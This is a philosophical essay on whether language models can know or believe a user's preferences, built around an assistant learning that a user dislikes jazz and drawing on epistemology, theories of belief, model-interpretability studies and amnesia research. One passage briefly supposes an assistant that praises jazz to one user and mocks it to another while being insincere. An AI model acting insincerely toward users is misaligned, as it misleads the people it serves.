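Finally, she may tell the truth and then change her mind outside the conversation. Suppose she truthfully says on Monday that she dislikes jazz. That weekend a friend plays her a jazz record that she loves, and a month later she returns to the same chat and asks about New Orleans. The adviser knew on Monday that she disliked jazz, but he doesn't know it now, because it is no longer true. If she later goes off jazz again, his belief will be true again, but only by luck, as in Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a stopped clock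 when it happens to show the right time. A human adviser can see that a month has passed and ask again, but a model can't unless the application puts dates into the context, because otherwise the transcript looks the same after a month as after a minute.

| Variant | True? | Justified? | Reliable method? | Sensitive? | Safe? | Does he know that she dislikes jazz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her taste is stable | Yes |
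| Guess from her age | Yes | Weakly at best | No | No | No, counting similar customers | No |
| Polite untruth | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, only that she said so |
| Change of mind | Not any more | Less as time passes | Less as time passes | No | No | No, only that she used to |

Some philosophers would add that whether someone knows a preference depends on what is at stake. Jason Stanley argues that the more important a question is, the harder it is to know the answer. If so, one casual remark might be enough for the adviser to know that the user dislikes jazz, while an equally casual "I can eat anything" wouldn't be enough for him to know that she can safely eat peanuts. This view is very controversial, and its critics think the traditional conditions can explain such cases.

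### Conditions for language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. They say that a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. Their definitions then differ in what they add:

- True belief, after Crispin Sartwell: the claim is true, and the model also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
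- Justified true belief, which they credit to Nozick: the claim is true, the model believes it, and the model or its reasoning is "partially interpretable", which they take to mean that the model can give a rationale.
- Knowledge as a basic state, after Williamson: the model has the claim in its "knowledge bank".
- Intellectual virtue, after Zagzebski: the claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates what causes the belief.
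- Useful prediction, after J. L. Austin: the model probably has true beliefs about the claim and about its relevant consequences.

Some of these translations are loose. Nozick is best known for sensitivity, which the list omits, and the "knowledge bank" version doesn't require the claim to be true, although Williamson requires truth.

To show that the definitions can conflict, Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't meet the true-belief definition. It meets the justification definition because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also meets the prediction definition because its claim that mammals don't lay eggs is mostly right.

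They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. The respondents were volunteers, many of them from mailing lists, and they were judging the models of 2024.

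The definitions work best for unchanging facts that a model learns in training, like the one about platypuses, and less well for a user's taste in music. The proposed test for justified belief traces a claim to training data that states it, or to reasoning from established facts. No training data states that this particular user dislikes jazz. One could treat her remark as the source instead, but that requires a rule for when a model is entitled to believe what a user says, and the definitions don't cover testimony.

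Only the proposed test for virtue deals directly with information in the context, and it is less demanding there. When a claim comes from training data, Fierro and colleagues want evidence that the model itself can tell reliable data from unreliable data. When it comes from the context, the researchers only need to know that the text is reliable and show that the model used it. A model that believed every user without question, as Quinn believes Kevin, could pass this test on the plain statement. Outside an experiment, nobody has checked whether the user meant what she said.

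The true-belief definition would also count some lucky guesses as knowledge. A model could be confident, based only on a user's age, that a 22-year-old dislikes jazz, happen to be right and say nothing inconsistent. Sartwell excludes lucky guesses by denying that a guess is a belief, but confident guesses do count as beliefs if belief is defined as high confidence. The model could probably also pass the justification test by giving a rationale about young people's tastes, unless the researchers checked whether the rationale was good. A sensitivity condition would exclude the guess, and researchers can test for sensitivity by changing what the user says about jazz while keeping her age the same.

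## Whether the model has beliefs about the user

The human travel adviser certainly has beliefs about the user. If a language model has no beliefs at all, it seems to follow that it can't know what she likes, however well its answers suit her:

1. To know that she dislikes jazz, the model must believe that she does.
2. The model has no beliefs.
3. So the model does not know that she dislikes jazz.

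Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Radford's quiz contestant seemed to know a date without believing it, which gives some reason to doubt that knowledge requires belief. But most philosophers think it does, and the dispute about language models is mainly about whether they have beliefs.

The argument can also run in reverse. Models correctly answer many questions, such as what the capital of France is, so they know things, and because knowing something involves believing it, they also have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describe this as the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs. Both arguments rely on the same link between knowledge and belief, and neither will persuade the other side. The sceptic assumes from the start that models have no beliefs, and someone who doubts that a model believes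 anything will also doubt that its correct answers show knowledge.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves call the reverse argument "too simple to be persuasive". People can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed by, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. Similarly, the user's sister could learn from the transcript that the user dislikes jazz, but nobody would say the transcript knows it. Whether the model is more like the adviser or the transcript depends on what a belief is.

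### Three theories of belief

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a set of tendencies. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

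A dispositionalist can't identify the model's belief about jazz without also identifying a desire. Suppose the assistant wants the user to enjoy her evening. Leaving out the jazz clubs would help satisfy that desire if she dislikes jazz, so an assistant that believes she dislikes it would leave them out. An assistant with the same belief that wanted to ruin her evening would send her to one.

The tendencies also have to extend beyond one itinerary. An assistant that believes she dislikes jazz should avoid restaurants with a jazz trio, suggest records other than jazz for her birthday, and tell her sister that she wouldn't want tickets to a jazz concert. The filter that deletes every line containing the word "jazz" has none of these tendencies. It would even leave Preservation Hall, a famous jazz venue, in her itinerary if the line didn't contain the word.

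Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, include conscious experiences among the tendencies that make up a belief. Believing that a user dislikes jazz, for example, might include a tendency to feel surprised at finding her in a jazz club. On this view, a system that behaved and reasoned in the right ways but had no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require consciousness.

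Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote an interpretationist definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. In the jazz case, an interpretationist can say that the assistant wants to suit the user and believes she dislikes jazz only if supposing this predicts what the assistant will do in many situations.

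Daniel Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Without this requirement, belief could seem too easy to have, since one could say that a thermometer believes the room is warm. "It deletes lines containing 'jazz'" predicts the filter perfectly, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. But nobody can predict which birthday present a large language model will choose by working through billions of weights by hand, so attributing beliefs to the model may be an observer's best way to predict the choice. The definition doesn't specify how good the predictions must be, however. If the assistant recommends a jazz club in one itinerary out of ten, interpretationists could disagree about whether it believes that the user dislikes jazz.

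Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that one infers from behaviour. A quasi-belief that the user dislikes jazz is a belief if interpretationism is the right theory of belief, but may not be one if belief also requires consciousness or a particular kind of internal state. The term lets people with different theories of belief agree on a description of the assistant, but it doesn't settle the sceptic's second premise. A quasi-belief that was true, and not just by luck, might meet every condition for knowledge except belief.

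Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and helps to produce behaviour in the right way. Schwitzgebel estimated in 2011 that probably most philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. In Jerry Fodor's version, the states must be capable of being true or false, they must have effects, and common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. For example, people who want to please someone and believe that she dislikes jazz tend not to take her to jazz clubs.

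Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI systems meet these conditions easily. Their main example is a set of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville, each run by a language model with a text file of memories. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a belief is an English sentence in the character's file, which can be true or false and directly affects what the character does.

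By this standard, a saved note reading "User dislikes jazz" would be a good candidate for a belief. In a single session without notes, the closest equivalent is the user's remark in the transcript. But a transcript also contains sentences the model shouldn't believe, such as a line from a short story or a friend's message saying "you'll love the jazz". The Smallville program treats the entries in the file as things the character has observed or concluded, while a model reading a transcript has to sort the reliable sentences from the rest. A representationalist should therefore look for the belief in the internal state that results from this sorting, rather than in the sentence itself.

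### Truth as the standard for belief

Even if a model has internal states that represent the user's taste, those states may not be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that beliefs have a special standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

Language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn only to predict how texts continue. Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state of such a model serves its purpose if it improves the predictions, whether or not it is true. A simplified and inaccurate picture of the world might even serve that purpose better than an accurate one. They conclude that models with only this training do not generally have beliefs.

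Chat assistants undergo further training, in which people rate their answers and may reward them for being truthful. Representing the truth then becomes part of the purpose of the models' internal states, so Hofweber and colleagues think these models may well have beliefs. The same could hold for models connected to a camera or trained on texts chosen for their truth. One difficulty Hofweber and colleagues mention is that raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true.

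This difficulty is more serious for beliefs about preferences than for beliefs about capital cities. A rater can look up the capital of France but not whether the writer of a test message really dislikes jazz, so she can only reward a reply that fits the message. If a state gets its standard of correctness from training, then the function of the model's state about the user may be to match the user's words rather than the user's taste. That state could still be a belief, but its content would be that the user said they dislike jazz.

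### Behaviour in a shared world

Shanahan has a different reason for denying that simple systems have beliefs. He argues that predicting the next word is not the same as knowing a fact. A model that predicts "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't thereby know anything about a star. He accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. To count as having beliefs, he requires a system to check them against the world, which includes revising them when new evidence comes in.

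In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his claim is about how to use the word "belief", which he considers "bound up with behaviour". He rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks language models are nothing but predictors of words and could never have beliefs. People first used "belief" for living, active creatures that change what they do when they find something out. If someone asks whether a pot is full of water, a person can walk over and look, but a simple chat assistant can't. There is less need for caution about using the word as developers give models images, the ability to fetch web pages and run programs, and eventually bodies. Even for ChatGPT, Shanahan is happy to tell a colleague that it "knows you're a computer scientist", as a loose way to make sense of a conversation. He could presumably say in the same sense that it knows the colleague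 dislikes jazz.

The example of the pot fits a person's tastes less well. Nobody can tell whether a woman dislikes jazz by looking at her. People usually find out by asking, and a chat assistant can ask too. If she writes that she has come to like jazz, her message is evidence from the world, and the assistant can change its suggestions. A text-only assistant can't watch her leave a concert early or notice that she only goes when her friends do, so it lacks some of the evidence a friend would have, but it has the kind people rely on most.

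Alison Gopnik makes a comparison similar to the one with an encyclopedia, describing language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a position they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models pass on information that people have written down, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

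Models write sentences nobody has written before, which is an obvious objection to the library view. Lederman and Mahowald answer it by imagining a program that replaces Shakespeare's name in a sentence about him with another name from its data. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words take their meaning from human writing, and the structure comes from the original sentence. More complex models can produce meaningful new text in a similar way. If an assistant writes "A cooking class would suit you better than a jazz club", a defender of the library view can say that the assistant has combined the user's own remark with other people's writing about New Orleans.

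Lederman and Mahowald find it much harder to explain cases where a model invents a name for something new. Suppose the assistant plans an evening for the user, calls it "the Quiet Crescent", and keeps using the name. The assistant can't have taken the reference from human writing, because nobody had used the name for that evening. The simplest explanation would be that the model intended to refer to the evening, and interpretationists can accept this without supposing that the model is conscious or even intelligent.

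The library comparison also leaves out that the assistant adapts its answers to this user. A library holds the same books for everyone, but a librarian who hears that a reader dislikes jazz will bring that reader different ones. Selection alone doesn't show belief, since an online catalogue can also exclude a genre. But the catalogue can only do this in ways someone has programmed, while a good librarian can also use what she has heard when the reader asks about restaurants, for example by not suggesting one with live jazz.

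### Replies to the sceptics

According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires, because they can answer questions and make suggestions. On this view, an assistant that suggests a cooking class because the user dislikes jazz must have beliefs. A sceptic can respond that the software produces text which people read as a suggestion. The disagreement is then about whether the assistant literally "suggests" anything, much as the reverse argument depended on whether it literally "knows" anything.

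Goldstein and Levinstein instead check models against existing theories of what it takes to represent the world. One objection is that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. They reply that a causal chain connects cats to the model's internal states, because cats cause people to write about cats and this writing affects the model. The chain is much shorter for a user's taste, since her dislike leads her to write the remark, which changes the model's calculation.

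Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that models only learn to predict words by arguing that representing the world may be a good means of doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point by comparing training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing, not for finding the truth, though they often find it anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor of words can't keep track of facts, but it is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model may represent the world accurately and ask whether accuracy is the purpose of its internal states.

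A third objection is that models merely memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small model that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A separate classifier used the model's internal activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The researchers had left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data, and the model played equally well in those. Memorisation is even less likely to explain how a model gets a new user's taste right, since her taste is not in the training data. But the model could still have memorised typical replies to people who say they dislike jazz.

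Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, which might seem to rule out its having beliefs. They reply that models do adapt to new information in their context. If the user writes "My friend was reading over my shoulder, I actually love jazz", the assistant should start including jazz clubs. If it kept leaving them out, Helton's condition would count against its having a belief about the user's taste.

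Goldstein and Levinstein reject these objections but don't conclude that models have beliefs. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but belief also requires stable tendencies to act, and the evidence for those is inconclusive. Assistants that can write and test software over many steps behave very much as if they had beliefs and plans. But their goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts with no record of earlier ones, and small changes in wording can change what they do.

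They think this instability may be the most serious threat. One possible response is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs, which affects which entity would be the knower. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different behaviour. An assistant that praises jazz to one person and mocks it to another might have the same goal and beliefs in both conversations and be insincere in at least one.

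### Four criteria for an internal belief

If a model may say things it doesn't believe, its answers are an uncertain guide to its beliefs. The usual methods of getting people to reveal what they think don't help much either. One can offer a person a dollar for a correct guess, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false. They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to preferences, these are:

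- Accuracy: the state is mostly correct about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Across many transcripts in which users sincerely say whether they like jazz, it should usually mark "this user dislikes jazz" as true for those who do.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. It should treat "she prefers the cooking class to the jazz club" and "she likes the jazz club less than the cooking class" alike, and mark the denial of either as false.
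- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects. A method that researchers developed on musical tastes should also work for food and hotels.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its answers. If researchers change the state for "she dislikes jazz" from true to false, the assistant should start recommending jazz clubs.

No single criterion is enough to show that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe classifiers that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had apparently learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

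Tests of preferences face a similar problem. If every user in the test is sincere, "she dislikes jazz" and "she said she dislikes jazz" are true in exactly the same transcripts, so a model state that represented only her words would seem to represent her taste. To tell the two apart, researchers would need transcripts in which a user misstates her taste and the rest of the conversation shows that she did.

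### Predicting many answers from one degree of belief

Beliefs also come in degrees, and Hofweber and colleagues suggest a simple way to measure them in a model. One asks whether a claim p is true, adds up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, and does the same for those that amount to no. The strength of the belief is then

credence(p) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a model that has read the user's remark has a 0.63 probability of agreeing that she dislikes jazz and a 0.07 probability of disagreeing. The remaining 0.30 goes to other replies, such as a refusal to discuss personal matters. By this method, the model's credence is 0.63 / 0.70, or 0.9. The method assumes the model answers honestly, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie. It also assigns a credence to any model, including one whose answer to this question is unrelated to its other behaviour.

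Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number explains a model's behaviour across many questions, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, models judged whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, they predicted the results of social science experiments.

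For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses: a numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of how likely something was, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Most of the decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. A model might have to act if the probability was above one third, or if missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or if it could win two points for being right and lose one for being wrong. They assumed that a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses, and that for each decision

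logit P(yes | z) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). The number α determines how high z must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no, and β determines how sharply its choices change around that point.

Suppose a model is offered a bet that wins it two points if the user dislikes jazz and loses it one if she doesn't. With β = 1 and α = ln 2, the odds that the model accepts are twice the odds, implied by z, that she dislikes jazz. If z is 0.9, those odds are 9 to 1, so the odds of accepting are 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If z is 0.2, the probability of accepting is about 33%.

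Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers on some of the cases. On the others, they inferred z from part of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. Predictions for capable models had concordance scores of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance measures how often the predictions rank cases in the right order, with 0.5 expected by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate both in a domain and for a question format that Smolin and Wilder had not used to estimate the numbers.

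Weaker models did worse, often needing a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. In the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined, which lends some support to measuring belief with a single question.

An interpretationist would count this as roughly the right kind of evidence, because attributing one belief to the model predicts many different actions, including some of a new kind. But all three domains concerned facts about the world, not the preferences of the person using the model. Werewolf comes closest, because a model has to infer something hidden about a speaker from what the players say. A direct test would give the model transcripts with varying evidence about users' tastes, and ask it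 for itineraries, gift ideas and bets as well as probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A program that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and applied 16 fixed rules to it would also pass their test perfectly. An interpretationist could say that such a program is better explained by its rules, or accept that it has a very simple belief. A representationalist would want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to z, which the experiment didn't examine.

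### How stable a belief has to be

Smolin and Wilder also looked at how much a model's degree of belief depends on its own reasoning. They had two models reason about the same case several times, without asking for a number, and then sampled several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict those that followed another, but usually less well than they predicted other responses that followed the same one. Two conversations that both begin with "I don't like jazz" could therefore diverge if the model reasons in one that the user might make an exception for New Orleans jazz, and in the other that she wouldn't.

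Other recent work gives more reason for doubt. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 study in which models' stated confidence didn't match their actions, and a 2026 study by Chacha Chen and colleagues, which found that models' probabilities are not consistently Bayesian. The inconsistency that Filbry and colleagues found between separate conversations is another reason for doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein report Raphaël Millière's argument that training chat assistants produces only shallow tendencies, which depend on the wording of the prompt, and not genuine deliberation about what to do.

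These findings are compatible with the high concordance scores, because a model can rank patients correctly by risk while giving probabilities that don't add up. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high can still show which room is warmest. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may also have degrees of belief, but not ones they hold directly as probabilities.

People are inconsistent too. Slovic's gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and nobody concluded that they had no beliefs about their chances of winning. So some instability in a model's answers doesn't establish the sceptic's second premise. It would be stronger evidence against belief if the user's remark affected only one kind of answer. If an assistant left jazz out of a list of activities but booked her a table at a jazz club when she asked for dinner, it would be hard to say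 that it believed she disliked jazz.

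## Whether knowledge must outlast the conversation

Suppose an assistant leaves jazz out of the list of activities, the dinner booking and the birthday present, all in one afternoon. The user closes the window, and the next day the same model recommends a jazz club to her in a new session. Many people would say that it never really knew her taste. One can set out their reasoning as an argument from memory:

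1. Knowing something is a standing condition, not a passing event.
2. A standing condition must outlast the occasion that produced it.
3. Nothing the user says in a session remains in the model afterwards.
4. So the model does not know what she prefers.

The third premise is true of the model itself, though a product may keep her remark in a saved note. The first two premises are about knowledge in general, so they can be tested on people.

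### Knowing as a capacity

A woman who knows that her friend dislikes jazz still knows it while she is asleep or thinking about something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent when the person is thinking about it, and standing or dispositional when they aren't. Representationalists usually explain standing beliefs as stored representations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and his memory may keep a representation of this fact for later use. On this account, the argument from memory looks strong, because a model without persistent memory seems to have nowhere to store such a representation.

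Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes dispositions without mentioning a store. A brittle glass is one that would shatter if something struck it, even if it never breaks. Ryle thinks "know" and "believe" also stand for dispositions, which can show in many different ways. A skater may insist that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, he doubts it. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, quotes Ryle's distinction between the two words. "Believe" stands for a tendency, which may lead a person right or wrong, while "know" stands for a capacity to "get things right".

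Capacities can be short-lived. If a glassmaker melts down a new glass an hour after making it, the glass was still brittle for that hour. Ryle's test for a capacity can also be completed in a morning. A soldier who hits the bull's eye may have been lucky, so to find out whether he can shoot, an observer watches whether he still gets close when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listens to the advice he gives the man next to him. If the soldier loses his sight that evening, it is still true that he could shoot that morning.

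The same goes for facts. A man looks up a restaurant's telephone number and repeats it to himself as he crosses the room to the phone. If his wife asks for the number on the way, he can tell her. A minute after the call he has forgotten it, but he did know it for about a minute. Longworth quotes an earlier paper in which Ryle calls knowing a "more or less enduring" condition, and a minute is long enough to distinguish a condition from a momentary event.

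So the second premise is false if it means that knowledge has to last beyond the conversation. We say that a student who crams for an exam and forgets everything by the weekend knew the material on the day. We can say the same of the man and the number, even if someone insists that he only held it in mind. The user's complaint the next morning is still fair, since the assistant no longer knows her taste, and a travel adviser who forgot every customer overnight would lose most of them.

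Some philosophers would question the first premise instead. John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford before Ryle, thought that knowing is most fundamentally an event in consciousness, which he called apprehending, and that standing knowledge is the capacity for such events. According to Longworth, Ryle held nearly the same view as late as 1945. By 1949 he was arguing that people show knowledge in too many ways for any single kind of event to be its proper exercise.

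Longworth doesn't find this convincing. A hard object resists being dented, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts people who walk into it, but its resistance to denting explains the other two. Knowledge could likewise have one basic exercise that explains the others. If that exercise is a conscious event, a model without consciousness knows nothing, and a better memory wouldn't change that. Cook Wilson's view is therefore a reason to doubt that models know things, but it is separate from the argument from memory.

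### A pause in the conversation

A model that needs a reminder to know a user's taste the next day doesn't know it before the reminder. The philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe shows why. Someone with a dispositional belief has already formed it and can call it up, whereas someone with a disposition to believe would form the belief in the right circumstances but hasn't yet. For example, anyone with a telephone directory would come to believe thousands of numbers on looking them up, but doesn't believe them beforehand.

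In a new session without notes, the model would treat the user as someone who dislikes jazz if she said so again. A stranger, or a different model that had never processed her words, would do the same, so this readiness to take people's word isn't a belief about her in particular.

In the first session, after her remark but before her question about New Orleans, the user doesn't have to say anything more about music for the answer to leave out jazz clubs. That resembles a dispositional belief, but it also suggests a better version of the argument from memory. Longworth describes standing knowledge as something people can keep through periods of unconsciousness. The man with the telephone number can think about the door handle for a second and still have the number. While the user is typing, however, the model isn't calculating anything for her, and everything that distinguishes her session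 from a stranger's is outside the weights.

If knowledge has to survive a pause, the model by itself loses its knowledge of a user's preferences at the end of each reply, long before the session ends. Someone defending the view that the model has this knowledge can accept this and say that it knows the preferences only while it is working on an answer. Or they can count the transcript as part of the knower.

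### The open-book objection

A critic may deny that the model knows the user's taste even while it is answering. On this view, the model only reads her preference from the conversation, like a candidate in an open-book exam who can find the date of a battle but doesn't know it. Without the book, the candidate couldn't give the date, just as the model couldn't state her preference if the application left out her remark.

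The best reply is that people come to know things by reading. An exam candidate who has just looked up the date of a battle and is writing about it knows when the battle took place. He didn't know it when he walked in and may not know it next week, but the critic must claim that he doesn't know it even while he writes. That would imply that nobody can learn anything from a book while it is open.

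Contrary to what the objection implies, the transcript also doesn't contain the full answer. It records the user's dislike of jazz, but the model has to draw on its training to identify places that play it. Similarly, candidates in a good open-book exam have to use the book on a problem that the book doesn't solve. The comparison with copying would be fair if the model could only repeat the user's words back to her.

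The model differs from the candidate in a way that helps the defender. A candidate can answer without opening the book. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, ask whether a person believes the contents of a page in front of them before reading it, and decline to give a general answer. That question does not arise for a user's remark in the model's context, because the model has always processed the remark before it produces the first word of its answer, although it may still give the remark too little weight.

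The critic can point to another difference: the candidate will remember the date for a while after he stops writing, but the model has to process the transcript again, or reuse saved results, to write its next reply. The answer to the open-book objection therefore shows that the model knows the user's preferences while it computes a reply, but doesn't explain how it could know them between replies.

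### People who cannot keep new facts

The closest human parallel is severe anterograde amnesia, in which a person can no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. The best-known patient, H.M., could hold conversations, name objects and answer questions about things he had learned long before. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers learned them in 7.3 rounds on average. H.M. had learned none of them when the researchers stopped after 20 rounds, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. Like a model whose training is over, he had a large stock of old knowledge and great difficulty adding to it.

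Suppose a visitor tells such a patient that she can't stand jazz, and he turns off the radio. It would be strange to say that he didn't know she disliked it. If he turns the radio on again fifteen minutes later, we would naturally say that he knew and has forgotten. This is another reason to reject the second premise, though Cook Wilson could reply that the patient was conscious of her dislike when he turned the radio off, while a model may not be conscious of a user's preference when it acts on it.

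An experiment reported in *How Do I Remember That I Know You Know That I Know?* comes close to the imagined case. It tracked the eye movements of people with amnesia as they interpreted a partner's remarks about a set of objects. They used the knowledge they shared with the partner well when it was immediately available to them, but failed badly when it wasn't. A model similarly needs the user's remark in its context.

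The parallel fails because people with amnesia can retain more than one might expect. *Development of shared information in communication despite hippocampal amnesia* (Hengst, Tranel and colleagues, 2006) reports on a game that patients played with a partner they knew well, such as a husband or wife. As Duff and colleagues describe it, each player had 12 cards with abstract black figures called tangrams, and a low barrier hid the cards but not the players' faces. The patient had to describe the cards so that the partner could arrange a matching set in the same order. Over 24 rounds, the four patients settled on short names for the figures, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person leaning against a tree. Their descriptions became shorter and quicker at the same rate as those of healthy players. The patients still remembered the names after half an hour and after six months, and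 the one patient tested after two years remembered them then too.

A stateless model can't do this because, unlike the patients, it isn't changed by earlier sessions. In a new session it would have to describe the figure from scratch, and if it arrived at "siesta man" again, that would be because the figure suggests the name.

The patients' learning was also limited. Duff and colleagues point out that the patients chose names that already made sense to them. When the partners made up the names, patients learned little. Patients also don't consistently talk as if they and the partner share a name, according to *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia*. A healthy player who has agreed on a name tends to say "the windmill", while a patient may go on saying "a windmill". The researchers suggest that patients may not be explicitly aware of what they share.

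A patient may therefore keep using a name without realising that the two of them agreed on it. A model, by contrast, can quote the user's remark about jazz exactly and say which message it came from, but the remark no longer affects its answers once the text has left its context. Ryle's view gives some reason to credit the patients with lasting knowledge of the names, since they can still get the descriptions right months later, but no reason to credit a model with lasting knowledge of a remark it can no longer access.

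During a session, however, the model has better access to what was said than H.M. did. A distraction could make him lose what he had just heard, but a transcript keeps the user's words through an hour of talk about hotels, much as good notes would for someone with a poor memory.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers describe a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because his notebook plays the part in his life that memory plays in hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake,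 he would have walked there instead, even though nothing in his head would have been different before he read it.

The main objection is that until Otto looks up the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, but that this would add a pointless step to every explanation of what she does. Their reply relies on Otto using the notebook all the time. They admit that if he consulted a guidebook once, people would be much less likely to credit him with a standing belief. Brie Gertler says the more contentious part of their argument is the step from thinking with outside tools to having beliefs outside the brain. Other critics object that ink on paper means something only because people read it, unlike whatever carries a belief in the brain.

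Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They have doubts about the fourth feature, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory. They also say that the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as a case loses these features, with no sharp line.

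In the jazz case, the user's dislike could be recorded in the transcript of an open session, in a saved note that software adds to every new context, or in an archived chat that neither the user nor the software ever opens.

| Condition | Transcript of an open session | Note that software always inserts | Archived chat nobody opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes, during that session | Yes, in every session | No |
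| Directly available | Yes, unless software trims it | Yes | No |
| Automatically endorsed | Usually | Usually | The model never gets the chance |
| Consciously endorsed before | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The saved note is the closest match to Otto's notebook, and it is more reliably available. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower or in the dark, though Clark and Chalmers consider this no worse than Inga losing access to her memory when she falls asleep. The model processes the inserted note every time it produces a word. The step in which the model accepted the remark and wrote the note comes closest to past endorsement. It is unknown whether anything conscious happened then, but it helps the defender that the fourth condition, which requires past conscious endorsement, is the least secure.

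The transcript is harder to judge because it lasts for only one conversation. Clark and Chalmers mention in a footnote that one could drop the historical part of their conditions and consider only what the person is disposed to do now. On that reading, the transcript meets the conditions for as long as the session stays open, including while the user is typing and the model is idle. If a long history of reliance is essential, the transcript doesn't meet them, and the user's remark is only something the model looks up.

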